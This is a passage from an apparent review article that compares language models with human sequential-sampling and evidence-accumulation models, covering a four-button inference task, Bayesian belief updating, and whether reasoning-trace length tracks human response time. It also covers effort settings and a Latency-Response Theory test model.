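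The models in this experiment use at most 12 billion parameters per token. Frontier models can do much more in a single forward pass, as the estimates for GPT-6 Astra in the previous section indicate, and may be able to count 40 letters directly. The experiment also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people's kernels would be flatter.

### Four buttons

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave both people and language models a different task, designed to separate gathering evidence from using it. A player sees up to four buttons, some of which are unavailable in any given round. Pressing a button shows red or green. One button gives red 90 per cent of the time and the other three give red half the time. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player must say which button is biased. Presses earn nothing, so the only reason to press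 a button is to learn about it. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400.

The ideal integrator adds log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to a button's total for each red result and subtracts 1.61 for each green, so one green outweighs two reds. In one 15-round game, button C gave five reds and two greens, A gave three reds and one green, and B and D each gave one red and one green. The totals are 0.15 for A, −0.28 for C and −1.02 for B and D, so A is the best answer, although C produced more reds and led for most of the game.

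To describe how a player departs from this ideal, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model with a few parameters. The total for each button follows

hₜ = (1 − β) hₜ₋₁ + Δhₜ

where Δhₜ is the new evidence, measured relative to the average over the buttons, and β describes memory. At β = 0 the player accumulates perfectly. A positive β means forgetting and produces recency: the factor of 0.7 in the earlier example corresponds to β = 0.3. A negative β means stubbornness and produces primacy. The probability of naming a button at the end is proportional to exp(κh) multiplied by a bias for that button. The strategy parameter κ works like the inverse of temperature. In the game above, a player with perfect memory and no bias names A 25 per cent of the time if κ is 0, 44 per cent if it is 1, and 89 per cent if it is 5. Another parameter describes how well the player avoids unavailable buttons.

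The fitted parameters can be compared directly between people and language models. The best models had β close to zero and κ well above 1, while weak models were forgetful or stubborn and chose almost at random. When a model reasoned for longer, β usually moved towards zero, κ rose and the biases shrank, which brought the model closer to skilled human players. People named the right button in about 61 per cent of games. Two variants of Llama that other researchers had trained on human choices from many psychology experiments did much worse. The larger, with 70 billion parameters, was right about 29 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It had to answer with a single token, though, so this comparison is better evidence about the value of reasoning than about the value of human data.

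Extra evidence also helped mainly the models that reasoned at length. A perfect player's success rate rises from 42 per cent after two rounds to 83 per cent after fifteen, a gain of 41 percentage points. Eight models that reasoned at length gained an average of 40 points over the same range. Of the models restricted to one token, only GPT-4.1 mini gained more than five points. Among 19 open models, the kind of training and prompting, from single-token answers to extended reasoning, explained 86 per cent of the variation in success, and model size explained 9 per cent.

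The first version of the paper compared players with a reference player trained by reinforcement learning. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, a later version under a new title, instead calculates the best possible play exactly, at 68 per cent success averaged over game lengths. Its model also allows the influence of evidence on button presses to grow as a game goes on, where the original model kept it constant. The abstract of the first version presents evidence accumulation as central to the effect of reasoning, but an analysis added in the later version changes that emphasis. It found that κ accounts for 63 per cent of the differences in how well models used the evidence they had, while memory mattered more for which buttons they pressed. The quality of a model's final answers therefore depends mainly on how consistently it acts on its total, and much less on whether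 early evidence has faded from that total.

A good fit does not show that a model computes the sum in the formula. In the game above, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, chose C at low effort, and its one-line reasoning mentioned only that C had come up red twice. Those were the first two of fifteen rounds, so this is an extreme form of primacy. At high effort it listed every round, calculated the proportion of reds for each button, and chose A because 3/4 is more than 5/7. A is the right answer, but comparing proportions is a different rule from adding log-likelihood ratios. Comparing proportions favors a button with a single red result over one with nine reds and one green, even though the second has the higher ideal total (3.68 versus 0.59). The two rules agree in many games, and a player who compares proportions can end up with a β near zero.

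Guiomar and colleagues also recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations, the internal numbers that each layer produces, in all 24 layers after every round of 50 games at each level of effort. They then trained linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the model's choice in each round from these numbers. Such probes can locate information about the choice, but they can't establish that the model keeps a running total. For that, the activations would also have to predict the total, and changing them would have to change the answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that this second condition can fail in a different experiment, reported in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which tested whether models use their own checks of a proposed answer. They could read the result of the check from a Llama model's activations, but altering those activations along the corresponding direction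 left its decision almost unchanged. The same kind of alteration did change a Gemma model's decision.

### Choosing what to look at

The button task also shows how well a model chooses which buttons to press for information. Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall from perfect play into two parts. Inference loss comes from naming the wrong button given the results the player has seen, and sampling loss comes from pressing less informative buttons. People lost 5.8 percentage points to inference and 1.5 to sampling. For the eight models tested at both low and high effort, longer reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 points on average, to about 3, which is better than the human average. It cut sampling loss by only 3.0 points, to about 5. Even at high effort, all of the eight except Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2.8 points, had significantly greater sampling loss than people.

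At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each button press and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, which suggests that the models did not just spend their effort on the final decision. Guiomar and colleagues take these counts as evidence that reasoning helps selectively with inference. But the contrast between 10.9 and 3.0 points is an average over eight models. For gpt-oss-20b, the only model whose tokens they counted, inference loss fell by about 7 points and sampling loss by about 6, so the token counts come from a model that showed little selectivity.

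In this task, the best button to press is the available one that, given the evidence so far, is most likely to be the biased one. Longer reasoning raised models' scores from 0.67 to 0.75, where 1 means always pressing the best available button. The remaining gap arises because models don't always use the accumulated evidence to choose the next press, not because they explore too little.

Bandit tasks reward exploration more directly. A player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, and each choice both earns a reward and provides evidence about the chosen option. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fitted choice models to behaviour in bandit tasks with two and four options. The fits separate directed exploration, which favours options the player knows less about, from random exploration, which is variation unrelated to what the player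 could learn. The experimenters could control how much o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned, and in these models more reasoning was associated with more directed and less random exploration.

Results from choices between two slot machines do not carry over to every search problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose which candidate to test next and compared them with six statistical strategies, including one that always takes the option with the highest predicted value and one that makes a small random change to the best candidate found so far. The language models picked candidates with low uncertainty more often than any of the six. Models with reasoning covered even less of the search space than the random-change strategy, because their choices clustered around candidates already in the conversation. A model can consider both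 slot machines at each step, but in a large space of molecules it first has to think of an option that nobody has mentioned, and reasoning did not help with that.

Parameters fitted to bandit tasks are also harder to interpret as evidence weights. A player who keeps choosing a high-reward option may have stopped learning about the other options, or may know that those options are uncertain and prefer the reward. The button task avoids this ambiguity by giving no reward for presses.

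### Beliefs between the first message and the last

Kernels and final choices show how much each piece of evidence mattered in the end, while asking a model after every message shows how its answer changes as evidence arrives. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 tosses of a coin, one per turn, and predicted the next toss each time. The coin landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal probability of heads after t tosses with h heads is (h + 1)/(t + 2). After 15 heads in 20 tosses, it is 16/22, or 0.73.

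The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small ones stayed too close to 0.5, and large ones often moved towards 0 or 1 while the ideal estimate remained moderate. Samanta and colleagues describe the large models as over-updating, but the error may instead arise when a model turns its estimate into an answer. The experimenters took the probability that a model gave to the answer "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. A model that correctly estimates the bias at 0.75, and has learned to answer with the likelier option, will put nearly all its probability on heads. In the terms of the button task, such a model has a high κ and perfect memory. With only one probability per turn, the experimenters cannot distinguish it from a model whose total has grown too large.

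The small models also gave visibly different estimates when the experimenters put all the tosses so far into one prompt instead of presenting them turn by turn. The information was the same, and an ideal integrator would give the same estimate either way. Some of what looks like poor accumulation is therefore difficulty with a long conversation. The difference between formats was smaller in larger models.

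A second task tested whether an accurate running belief leads to a good decision. The models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, and had to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Part of the gap between the models and the ideal reasoner was expected, because the ideal reasoner had fuller information about each type. In a medical task, models rated moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes. They also judged urgency less accurately when they took part in the conversation with the patient than when they only read the same messages.

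Much of the evidence a deployed model receives is less tidy than a coin toss. It may be a search result, a calculator's output or a remark by the user, and it often arrives when the model already leans towards an answer. Kawada and Kellis studied this situation in twelve models and eight subject areas, with over ten million trials. They first measured how probable each answer was before any outside message, and then proposed a particular answer to the model. Their law for the result is

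final log odds = c × initial log odds + tilt

where the tilt is the push from the message and c is the weight on the model's initial view. A rational reasoner has c = 1, because new evidence adds to old evidence without erasing it. On arithmetic problems, they measured c between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model favours the correct answer by 9 to 1, then receives a message that supports a wrong answer by 4 to 1. A rational reasoner would still favour the correct answer by 9/4, or 2.25 to 1. With an exponent of c = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 9 to the power 0.4, or 2.4 to 1, and the wrong answer becomes more likely, with a probability of 62 per cent.

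The law has the same form as the memory equation of the button task, with c in place of 1 − β. It predicts order effects when applied to each new message in turn. Suppose a model has no initial preference and c = 0.4. Two equally strong messages that support the same answer have a combined effect of 1.4 times one message, where a rational reasoner would get 2. If they support different answers, the model favors the later one, because the first keeps only 0.4 of its strength when the second arrives. Kawada and Kellis found both a combined effect smaller than the sum and a dependence on order. The weight also depends on the message's source. Models stayed closer to their initial view when a user stated a value than when a tool returned the same value.

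In a sequential sampling model, evidence that a person recognises as worthless should not change the running total, but such evidence can sway language models. When Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed answer by itself, the models correctly rejected it, but they then adopted the same answer when they received it as outside evidence while solving the problem. In logic problems, this happened with 93 to 100 per cent of the rejected answers. The weight a model gives a piece of evidence therefore can't be used to measure how good the model judges that evidence to be.

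### Who decides when the evidence ends

In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter decides when the model must answer, so there is no boundary to estimate. The button task yields a memory parameter and a choice parameter for each model, but a cautious model and a hasty one would see the same number of rounds. The parameter κ measures how reliably a given total leads to the matching answer, not how large a total the model would have waited for.

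The exception is a second experiment by Xue and colleagues, in which models played ten letter-counting games in one conversation, without reasoning, and could answer before the twentieth letter. After each game they were told only whether their answer was correct. Despite this feedback, over the ten games the models gave less probability to the correct letter, became more confident, and put still more weight on the final letter. About 12 per cent of games ended early, and the experimenters excluded these from the kernels, which require complete sequences.

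Those early answers are the closest thing in this work to a response time set by the model itself. In games without distractors, the final count was 11 to 9. Suppose a perfect counter answered as soon as one letter led by a fixed amount. It would stop early in 88 per cent of games with a required lead of three, 26 per cent with a lead of five, and 10 per cent with a lead of six. An early-stopping rate of 12 per cent would thus suggest a fairly wide boundary. But these models do not count well, and they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the count, such as a fixed small chance of answering at each turn. Researchers would need the count at each early answer to tell a boundary from random stopping. They would also need to penalize waiting, which was not done here, because a real boundary should narrow as the penalty for waiting for another letter rises.

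## Whether reasoning length tracks human response time

A reasoning model normally ends its own trace, so the trace's length can vary from problem to problem, as human response time does. If the two are comparable, problems that take people longer should also produce longer traces. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published three letters criticizing it in early 2026 and a reply to each.

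### Within tasks and across tasks

De Varda and colleagues compared people with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on seven tasks. These were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about short everyday stories, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The study's two main results, as reported in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), were that the length of the model's reasoning trace correlated with human response time at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 across tasks.

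The within-task figure compares problems of one kind, such as easy and hard syllogisms. In the version of the method that Hu and Wang use, each problem has a token count C and an average human response time RT, and the correlation over all problems in the task is

r = Corr(log C, log RT)

The logarithms keep a few very long traces or response times from dominating the result. The figure of 0.57 is the mean of the correlations for each task, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025). Squaring these two values shows that trace length accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in human times in the task with the weakest correlation and 79 per cent in the task with the strongest.

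The across-task correlation is calculated from one mean token count and one mean response time per task, so seven tasks give seven points, however many problems and people each task included. Seven points are enough to rule out chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.996, but a few extreme tasks can produce most of such a correlation. According to MIT News, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. With these two extremes, the correlation could reach 0.9 even if the order of the other five tasks were reversed between people and models. Tasks also differ in how much there is to read, and a sum in digits is much shorter than a story.

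Hu and Wang repeated the comparison without ARC, using two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The correlation across tasks was 0.89. There are only 720 ways to pair six token averages with six response times, and about 12 of them would give a correlation at least that high.

Within the ARC puzzles, trace length only weakly tracks human response time. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the published data using rank correlations, which compare only the order of the problems. The correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace. As a group, the ARC puzzles take people unusually long and produce unusually long traces, but trace length is a weak predictor of which puzzles will take people longest.

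### The objections and the replies

In a letter, Dujmović compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, so their travel times would correlate almost perfectly, but this would reveal nothing about wings or engines. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation between reasoning length and human response time is a regularity worth explaining in its own right. According to Hu and Wang, they defended it as a similarity in what a rational solver would do with a problem and made no claim about the algorithm. This defends the correlation, but not the claim a diffusion model would add about the process, which is that evidence accumulates noisily to a boundary.

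In a letter, Hu questions whether traces reflect the effort of thinking at all. A trace may serve as scaffolding, text that makes a good answer more likely without recording the computation behind it. Training can also reward features of the text itself, so a model may write at length for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The reply was that a trace's length can predict human thinking time even if the trace is not faithful. Psychologists use response times even though people's spoken accounts of their own reasoning are not a transparent record either. This is a good defence of the correlation, but a sequential sampling model also requires the steps it counts to change the balance of evidence.

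The most relevant letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the tasks, from no trace to high effort. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. In a set of twelve sums, the model also wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern without putting extra computation into harder problems.

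Part of the accuracy result is a ceiling effect. Wang excluded arithmetic because all the reasoning models already answered nearly everything correctly, which left almost no room for longer traces to improve accuracy. The result from the condition without a trace is harder to dismiss. If a model does equally well with no trace, it can solve those problems without writing out any reasoning, and trace length is at best a by-product of difficulty.

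De Varda and colleagues replied that models do write more for more complex problems, and that long traces for trivial sums such as 2 + 2 reflect a minimum amount of text written for every problem. In the drift-diffusion model, this minimum would be non-decision time. Hu and Wang tested the reply on four kinds of arithmetic difficulty: subtraction rather than addition, carrying, a third number to add, and a second digit. They compared easier and harder problems in digits and in words, for both models and at three effort settings. The harder problems produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Because the effort settings barely changed the traces, these amount to about 16 separate tests, but the direction is very consistent. Carrying slowed people reliably only when the problem was in digits, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern, which wordiness alone would not explain.

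An earlier experiment cited by Hu and Wang poses another difficulty for Vankov and colleagues' explanation. In that experiment, student models learned to reason by imitating the traces of a reasoning model. The students still wrote long traces, but the average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for their teachers. If the correlation came from copying examples that are longer for harder problems, imitation should have preserved it. However, the students may be less capable, and different problems may be hard for them.

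Reasoning length also depends on things other than the difficulty that slows people down. In an implicit association test, people sort words faster when the pairings match common stereotypes. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 likewise used more tokens for pairings that go against common associations, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for pairings that matched race and gender stereotypes. Longer reasoning can therefore have different causes in different models.

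### Removing the length of the question

Longer questions take longer to read and may also lead to longer traces, so trace length and response time would be correlated even if people and models did not find the same decisions difficult. Arthur (2026) removed this effect statistically in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The second explanation is correct.

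Arthur gave 160 such problems to 120 people, who each answered 40. Text length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. Arthur used text length to predict both response time and token count, on logarithmic scales, and then correlated the variation that text length did not predict. The remaining correlation was between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models, with gpt-oss-120b the highest, so reading time does not fully explain the correlation between token count and response time.

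DeepSeek-V3, asked to think step by step, reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but with 160 problems the difference could be due to chance. Hu and Wang argue that a model acquires its resemblance to human timing when it is trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Arthur's comparison does not show how much of the resemblance existed before that training.

Arthur chose this task because the form of the question does not show how hard it is. In a syllogism, by contrast, a phrase such as "some A are not B" signals a hard problem, and a model that had learned such signals could write more without searching for an answer. People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 83 per cent of the time where DeepSeek-R1 was right, and 48 per cent of the time where it was wrong. But 48 per cent is about what guessing would give, which suggests that some of these problems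 are ambiguous. The dataset's makers had filtered it to keep pairs of explanations that an earlier language model could not easily tell apart. An ambiguous question may slow people and lengthen models' traces for different reasons.

Most of Arthur's results use one trace per problem at a temperature of zero. Three models also answered each problem 10 or 25 times at a higher temperature, and Arthur averaged the lengths. This raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The smaller gain for DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically reliable. The correlation for gpt-oss-20b settled only after about 19 runs. If its gain comes entirely from averaging out noise, a single trace is a little over half as reliable as the average for measuring a problem's usual length ((0.41/0.55)² ≈ 0.56). This estimate is rough because the temperature also changed, but it suggests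 that studies with one trace per problem understate how closely reasoning length tracks human response time.

### Human disagreement is easier to predict than human time

The match is weaker for questions with no correct answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) derived 210 short inferences from an existing dataset of commonsense questions, such as inferring crop loss from a drought in the region. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times.

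Reasoning traces were longer for inferences on which people disagreed more. This correlation was highest for Gemini 3, at 0.50, and was at least 0.30 for most of the models. The highest correlation between trace length and human response time was only 0.25, for Qwen3. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the relation between trace length and human cognitive load is far from clear.

They also found that human disagreement correlated with human response time at only 0.31, which makes the low figure less surprising. Even a trace length that reproduced human disagreement perfectly would predict response time no better than that. People also answered by moving a slider, and the time this takes has little to do with difficulty. The result shows that trace length can track how debatable a question is, and that human response times in this task are a poor measure of it.

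The results also point to a difference from the drift-diffusion model, in which weak evidence makes decisions both slower and less consistent. Gemini 3 wrote more about the debatable inferences, but its 30 ratings varied less than the human ratings on all 210 items. The comparison is imperfect because the human spread comes from differences between people, while the model's comes from repeated runs. Higher temperatures did not close the gap, and some models produced endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Claude Opus 4.6, which Kamath and colleagues tested separately, gave almost the same rating every time and returned no reasoning trace, so its reasoning length could not be compared with human response time.

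### What a correlation across problems leaves open

A correlation between reasoning length and human response time across problems shows that the same problems take more work for both models and people. It can arise without the noise, threshold or choice between options that sequential sampling models assume. For example, a program that prints every step of long addition would write more for larger numbers, so the length of its output would correlate well with human times. Yet it would never make an error, would write the same number of lines each time for the same sum, and could not trade speed for accuracy.

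Sequential sampling models make predictions that such a program does not meet. Repeated answers to one question should vary in time, as in the dot experiments, with a long tail of slow answers that gets longer when the question is harder. The model must also predict how long errors take, and difficulty should affect accuracy and time differently than an instruction to be careful does.

Little of the published evidence can test these predictions. Hu and Wang ran their models at a temperature of zero, so they got one length per problem rather than a distribution. The data that Wang reanalysed also contain only one answer per model and problem, although comparing right and wrong answers by length gives some indication that people and models differ in when they give up. Arthur's repeated runs and the 30 samples of Kamath and colleagues could show the shape of the distributions, but both studies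 used the averages. The human data are also limited, because Arthur's participants spent an average of 9.2 minutes on the whole study, or up to about 14 seconds per problem, while Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the drift-diffusion model only for decisions that take less than about 1.5 seconds.

A correlation of logarithms also does not measure the size of the effect. If a harder problem takes people 20 per cent longer and makes the model's reasoning trace ten times as long, the correlation can still be perfect. The size matters in a diffusion model because it determines how much the drift rate must differ between problems.

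### Effort settings and the boundary

Many reasoning models have an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. This setting resembles the instruction to favour speed or accuracy in human experiments, which changes the decision boundary. Hu and Wang tested whether it affects how closely reasoning length tracks human response time. For gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six tasks, the average within-task correlation was almost identical at every level, between 0.51 and 0.52. However, their statistical test favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence.

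A more basic problem with the result is that the setting hardly changed the traces. On arithmetic, the ratio of tokens at high effort to tokens at low effort was about 1. Hu and Wang note that a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation failed. They conclude that the setting is an upper limit on length, while training determines how many tokens each problem gets. If so, the setting resembles a deadline that most decisions finish well before, and it doesn't indicate how much evidence the model requires. An upper limit should shorten only the longest traces, and Hu and Wang did find larger differences on tasks with longer traces. But a setting that multiplied every trace by the same modest factor would also produce that result.

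Even if the setting had worked, the correlation would be the wrong place to look for a boundary. Take an easy problem with a drift rate of 1 and a hard one with a drift rate of 0.5. The formulas for accuracy and mean decision time give these values:

| Boundary | Easy problem | Hard problem | Hard time ÷ easy time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% correct, time 0.76 | 73% correct, time 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 99.8% correct, time 2.99 | 95% correct, time 5.43 | 1.8 |

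The hard problem takes longer than the easy one at both boundaries, so the problems stay in the same order and the correlation with human times can stay high. A wider boundary slows both decisions, especially on the hard problem, where accuracy also rises most. A setting that only made the model wordier would multiply both times by the same factor and leave accuracy unchanged. A correlation of logarithms would then stay exactly the same, so Hu and Wang's stable correlation does not distinguish a more cautious model from a wordier one.

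In other tasks, effort settings have large effects. In Guiomar and colleagues' button experiment, gpt-oss-20b wrote one line at low effort and thousands of tokens at high effort. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* measured how far models follow suggestions such as a preselected option. GPT-5's reasoning cost almost 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium effort. More effort also made the strongest models less likely to follow the nudge. A wider boundary would produce the same pattern of longer traces and better choices.

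A better method would also produce these results. In the button game, gpt-oss-20b also used more of the evidence at high effort, which in a diffusion model would raise the drift rate. Ratcliff and McKoon could treat their instruction as a change of boundary because the same drift rates fitted the data under both instructions. The same drift rates would also have to fit the data across effort settings before effort could be treated as a change of boundary.

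More reasoning effort does not always change the answer. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high effort on 30 inferences and found no reliable change in any model's median rating on any of them. Higher effort could still have widened the decision boundary, because a wider boundary makes choices more consistent and these models were mostly consistent already.

### Length as a rational use of effort

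De Varda and colleagues' reply to Dujmović suggests another way to explain the correlation. People and models may spend longer on the same problems because extra work on those problems is worth more. This is the idea of resource rationality, in which a good reasoner weighs the benefit of thinking further against its cost. Wang writes the value of one more unit of deliberation as

value = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

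Here sₜ is the reasoner's state after t units, V is the expected value of stopping in that state with the best available answer, and κ is the penalty for one more unit. The reasoner should continue while the result is positive.

The boundary in a diffusion model can be the solution to a problem of this kind, as in the work of Bogacz and colleagues on reward per minute. However, the formula covers only the next step, which sometimes leads to stopping too early. In the example of the coin that lands one way 60 per cent of the time, a lead of one gives a 60 per cent chance of being right. The next toss raises that to 69 per cent or lowers it to 50, but the average is still 60, so someone who considers only that toss would stop, even though several more tosses may be worthwhile.

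Under resource rationality, a hard problem deserves more time if progress is likely and less if it looks hopeless, so harder problems need not always take longer. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) examined over 12 million online chess games and found that people thought longer in positions where further computation was more beneficial. This relation was stronger among better players.

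Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for similar behaviour in DeepSeek and Qwen models. Each puzzle was a table of trials that showed which variables were on and whether an outcome occurred. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model had to identify them. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16. Across 3,000 puzzles, responses grew in proportion to the number of variables and the number of trials. They were also longer when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on", or its opposite. Under the rule "both are on", a single trial in which the outcome occurs rules out every pair with a variable that is off, but under the "exactly one" rule each trial usually rules out far fewer pairs.

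Growing length is weak evidence of a rational trade-off, because any fixed procedure produces more text for a larger table. The choice of method is better evidence. The models mostly checked pairs one at a time when there were few variables, but with many variables they more often went through the trials and crossed out pairs, except where the rule made that inefficient. Hu, Roshan and Varma emphasise that the models did this even though training had not explicitly penalised longer computation. However, the number of pairs and trials predicted only a modest part of the choice of method. The experiment included no human participants, so the lengths remain a prediction about how long people would take.

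The chess study measured the benefit of further thought separately from the time players took, and language model researchers need to do the same. Wang proposes randomly assigning token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and recording accuracy at each limit. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, long traces are worth generating even when some of them fail, but if it levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text does little to improve the answer.

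Such an experiment would also test the diffusion model more directly than any correlation with human times. If the experimenter ends the process at time t, a diffusion with drift rate v and no bias picks the correct option with probability Φ(v√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the noise is again set to 1. With a drift rate of 0.5, accuracy would be 69 per cent after one unit of time, 84 per cent after four and 98 per cent after sixteen. As long as the limit cuts the trace off before the model would have stopped, accuracy at each time depends on the drift rate and not on the boundary, which is the amount of evidence required to stop. The lengths of traces that the same model ends by itself would then indicate where the boundary is.

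## Fitting answers and reasoning length together

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a drift-diffusion model, a linear ballistic accumulator or any other race model to a language model's choices, using reasoning length or any other measure as response time. So there are apparently no estimates of a language model's drift rate or boundary to compare with those for Ratcliff and McKoon's students. Several studies come close, but each lacks some of what such a fit needs.

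The accumulation model of the button task in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* has parameters for memory and choice, but it uses no response times and has no threshold. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) follows how the probabilities of competing answers change during a reasoning trace and measures each path's exploration, revision, movement and commitment. Two traces can end with similar accuracy and uncertainty after very different paths. The measures describe those paths but include no rule for when they end.

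*AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025) has nearly the right kind of data for a joint fit. People and reasoning models each saw two synthetic social media posts and chose the one more likely to violate a hate speech policy, so every choice had two options and a duration, measured in seconds for people and tokens for models. The analysis used regression to predict human times from token counts and did not estimate how much evidence people or models required. *A race to belief* (2025) fitted a diffusion model to how people come to trust AI and human informants. It estimated an average drift rate of about 0.1 and a boundary of about 3.2, but these numbers describe the people, not the AI.

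### Latency-Response Theory

The most developed joint model of answers and reasoning length comes from educational testing. Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, uses right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test taker is and how hard each question is. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, treated language models as the test takers and added reasoning length as a second outcome. In slightly different notation, their model is

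P(model i answers question j correctly) = Φ(αⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

log Tᵢⱼ ~ Normal(ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ, λⱼ)

The first line is ordinary item response theory. θᵢ is the model's latent ability, bⱼ is higher for easier questions, and αⱼ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In the second line, Tᵢⱼ is the number of reasoning tokens and τᵢ is the model's latent speed, which is higher for models that write less. Each question has a typical log length ωⱼ, a sensitivity to speed φⱼ and a leftover variance λⱼ. If ω is 8 and φ is 1, a model of average speed typically writes about 3,000 tokens, and a model one standard deviation faster writes about 1,100.

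A single number, ρ, connects the two lines. It is the correlation between ability and speed across models, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Once many traces have given a precise estimate of a model's speed, the variance of its ability falls from 1 to 1 − ρ², even before any answers are graded. With ρ = −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues used in their simulations, the variance falls to 0.36, and a model one standard deviation slower than average has an expected ability 0.8 above average.

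Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems. More able models tended to write longer traces on all four sets. The correlation was strong, especially on the harder sets. In a test with 100 questions, the researchers estimated each model's ability from four fifths of the questions and predicted its answers to the rest. The mean absolute error was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for item response theory alone. Item response theory did unusually badly in one of the five rounds, but without that round the errors would still be 0.170 and 0.238.

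However, mean absolute error can reward overconfident forecasts. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of solving a question, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100 per cent has an expected error of 0.30. Some of the gain may therefore come from more extreme predictions. A logarithmic score, which penalises overconfidence, would show whether it does.

Adding length also changes which model ranks higher. On the hardest problem set, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 15 problems with an average of 5,168 tokens, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 14 with an average of 5,922. Item response theory ranks the Thinking model higher, but Latency-Response Theory ranks the Instruct model higher, partly because it wrote more. Length isn't the only factor, since Qwen3-32B ranked below both models despite also solving 14 problems and averaging 8,333 tokens.

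In a diffusion model, differences in drift rate (the quality of evidence) alone would make the more accurate models faster and ρ positive, while differences in boundary (caution) alone would make them slower and ρ negative. The negative correlation would therefore be expected if differences in caution outweighed differences in the quality of evidence. But developers also train their stronger models to write long traces, and those traces may contain better methods, which would raise the drift rate per problem while using more tokens. One ability score and one speed score per model cannot separate these explanations.

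Latency-Response Theory contains no accumulating evidence and no threshold. Xu and colleagues chose its framework because it does not commit to a cognitive mechanism. In a diffusion model with a fixed boundary, moving the drift rate towards zero makes choices both slower and less accurate. Latency-Response Theory has separate parameters for a question's difficulty and its typical reasoning length, so a hard question can have long or short reasoning. Because the model can fit either pattern, its fit to one of them is not evidence for accumulation.

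### A process behind the test score

Statisticians have built joint models for human test takers in which accumulating evidence produces both the answer and the time. Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, let the evidence Z start at zero and change by

dZ = −(σ²/2) tanh((Z − μ)/2) dt + σ dW

where μ is the question's discrimination multiplied by the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The push always points towards μ and weakens as Z gets close to it, whereas the drift in the standard model is constant. The person answers correctly if Z reaches +A first and incorrectly if it reaches −A first. Each question has its own threshold A, so two questions can be equally hard for someone and still take different amounts of time.

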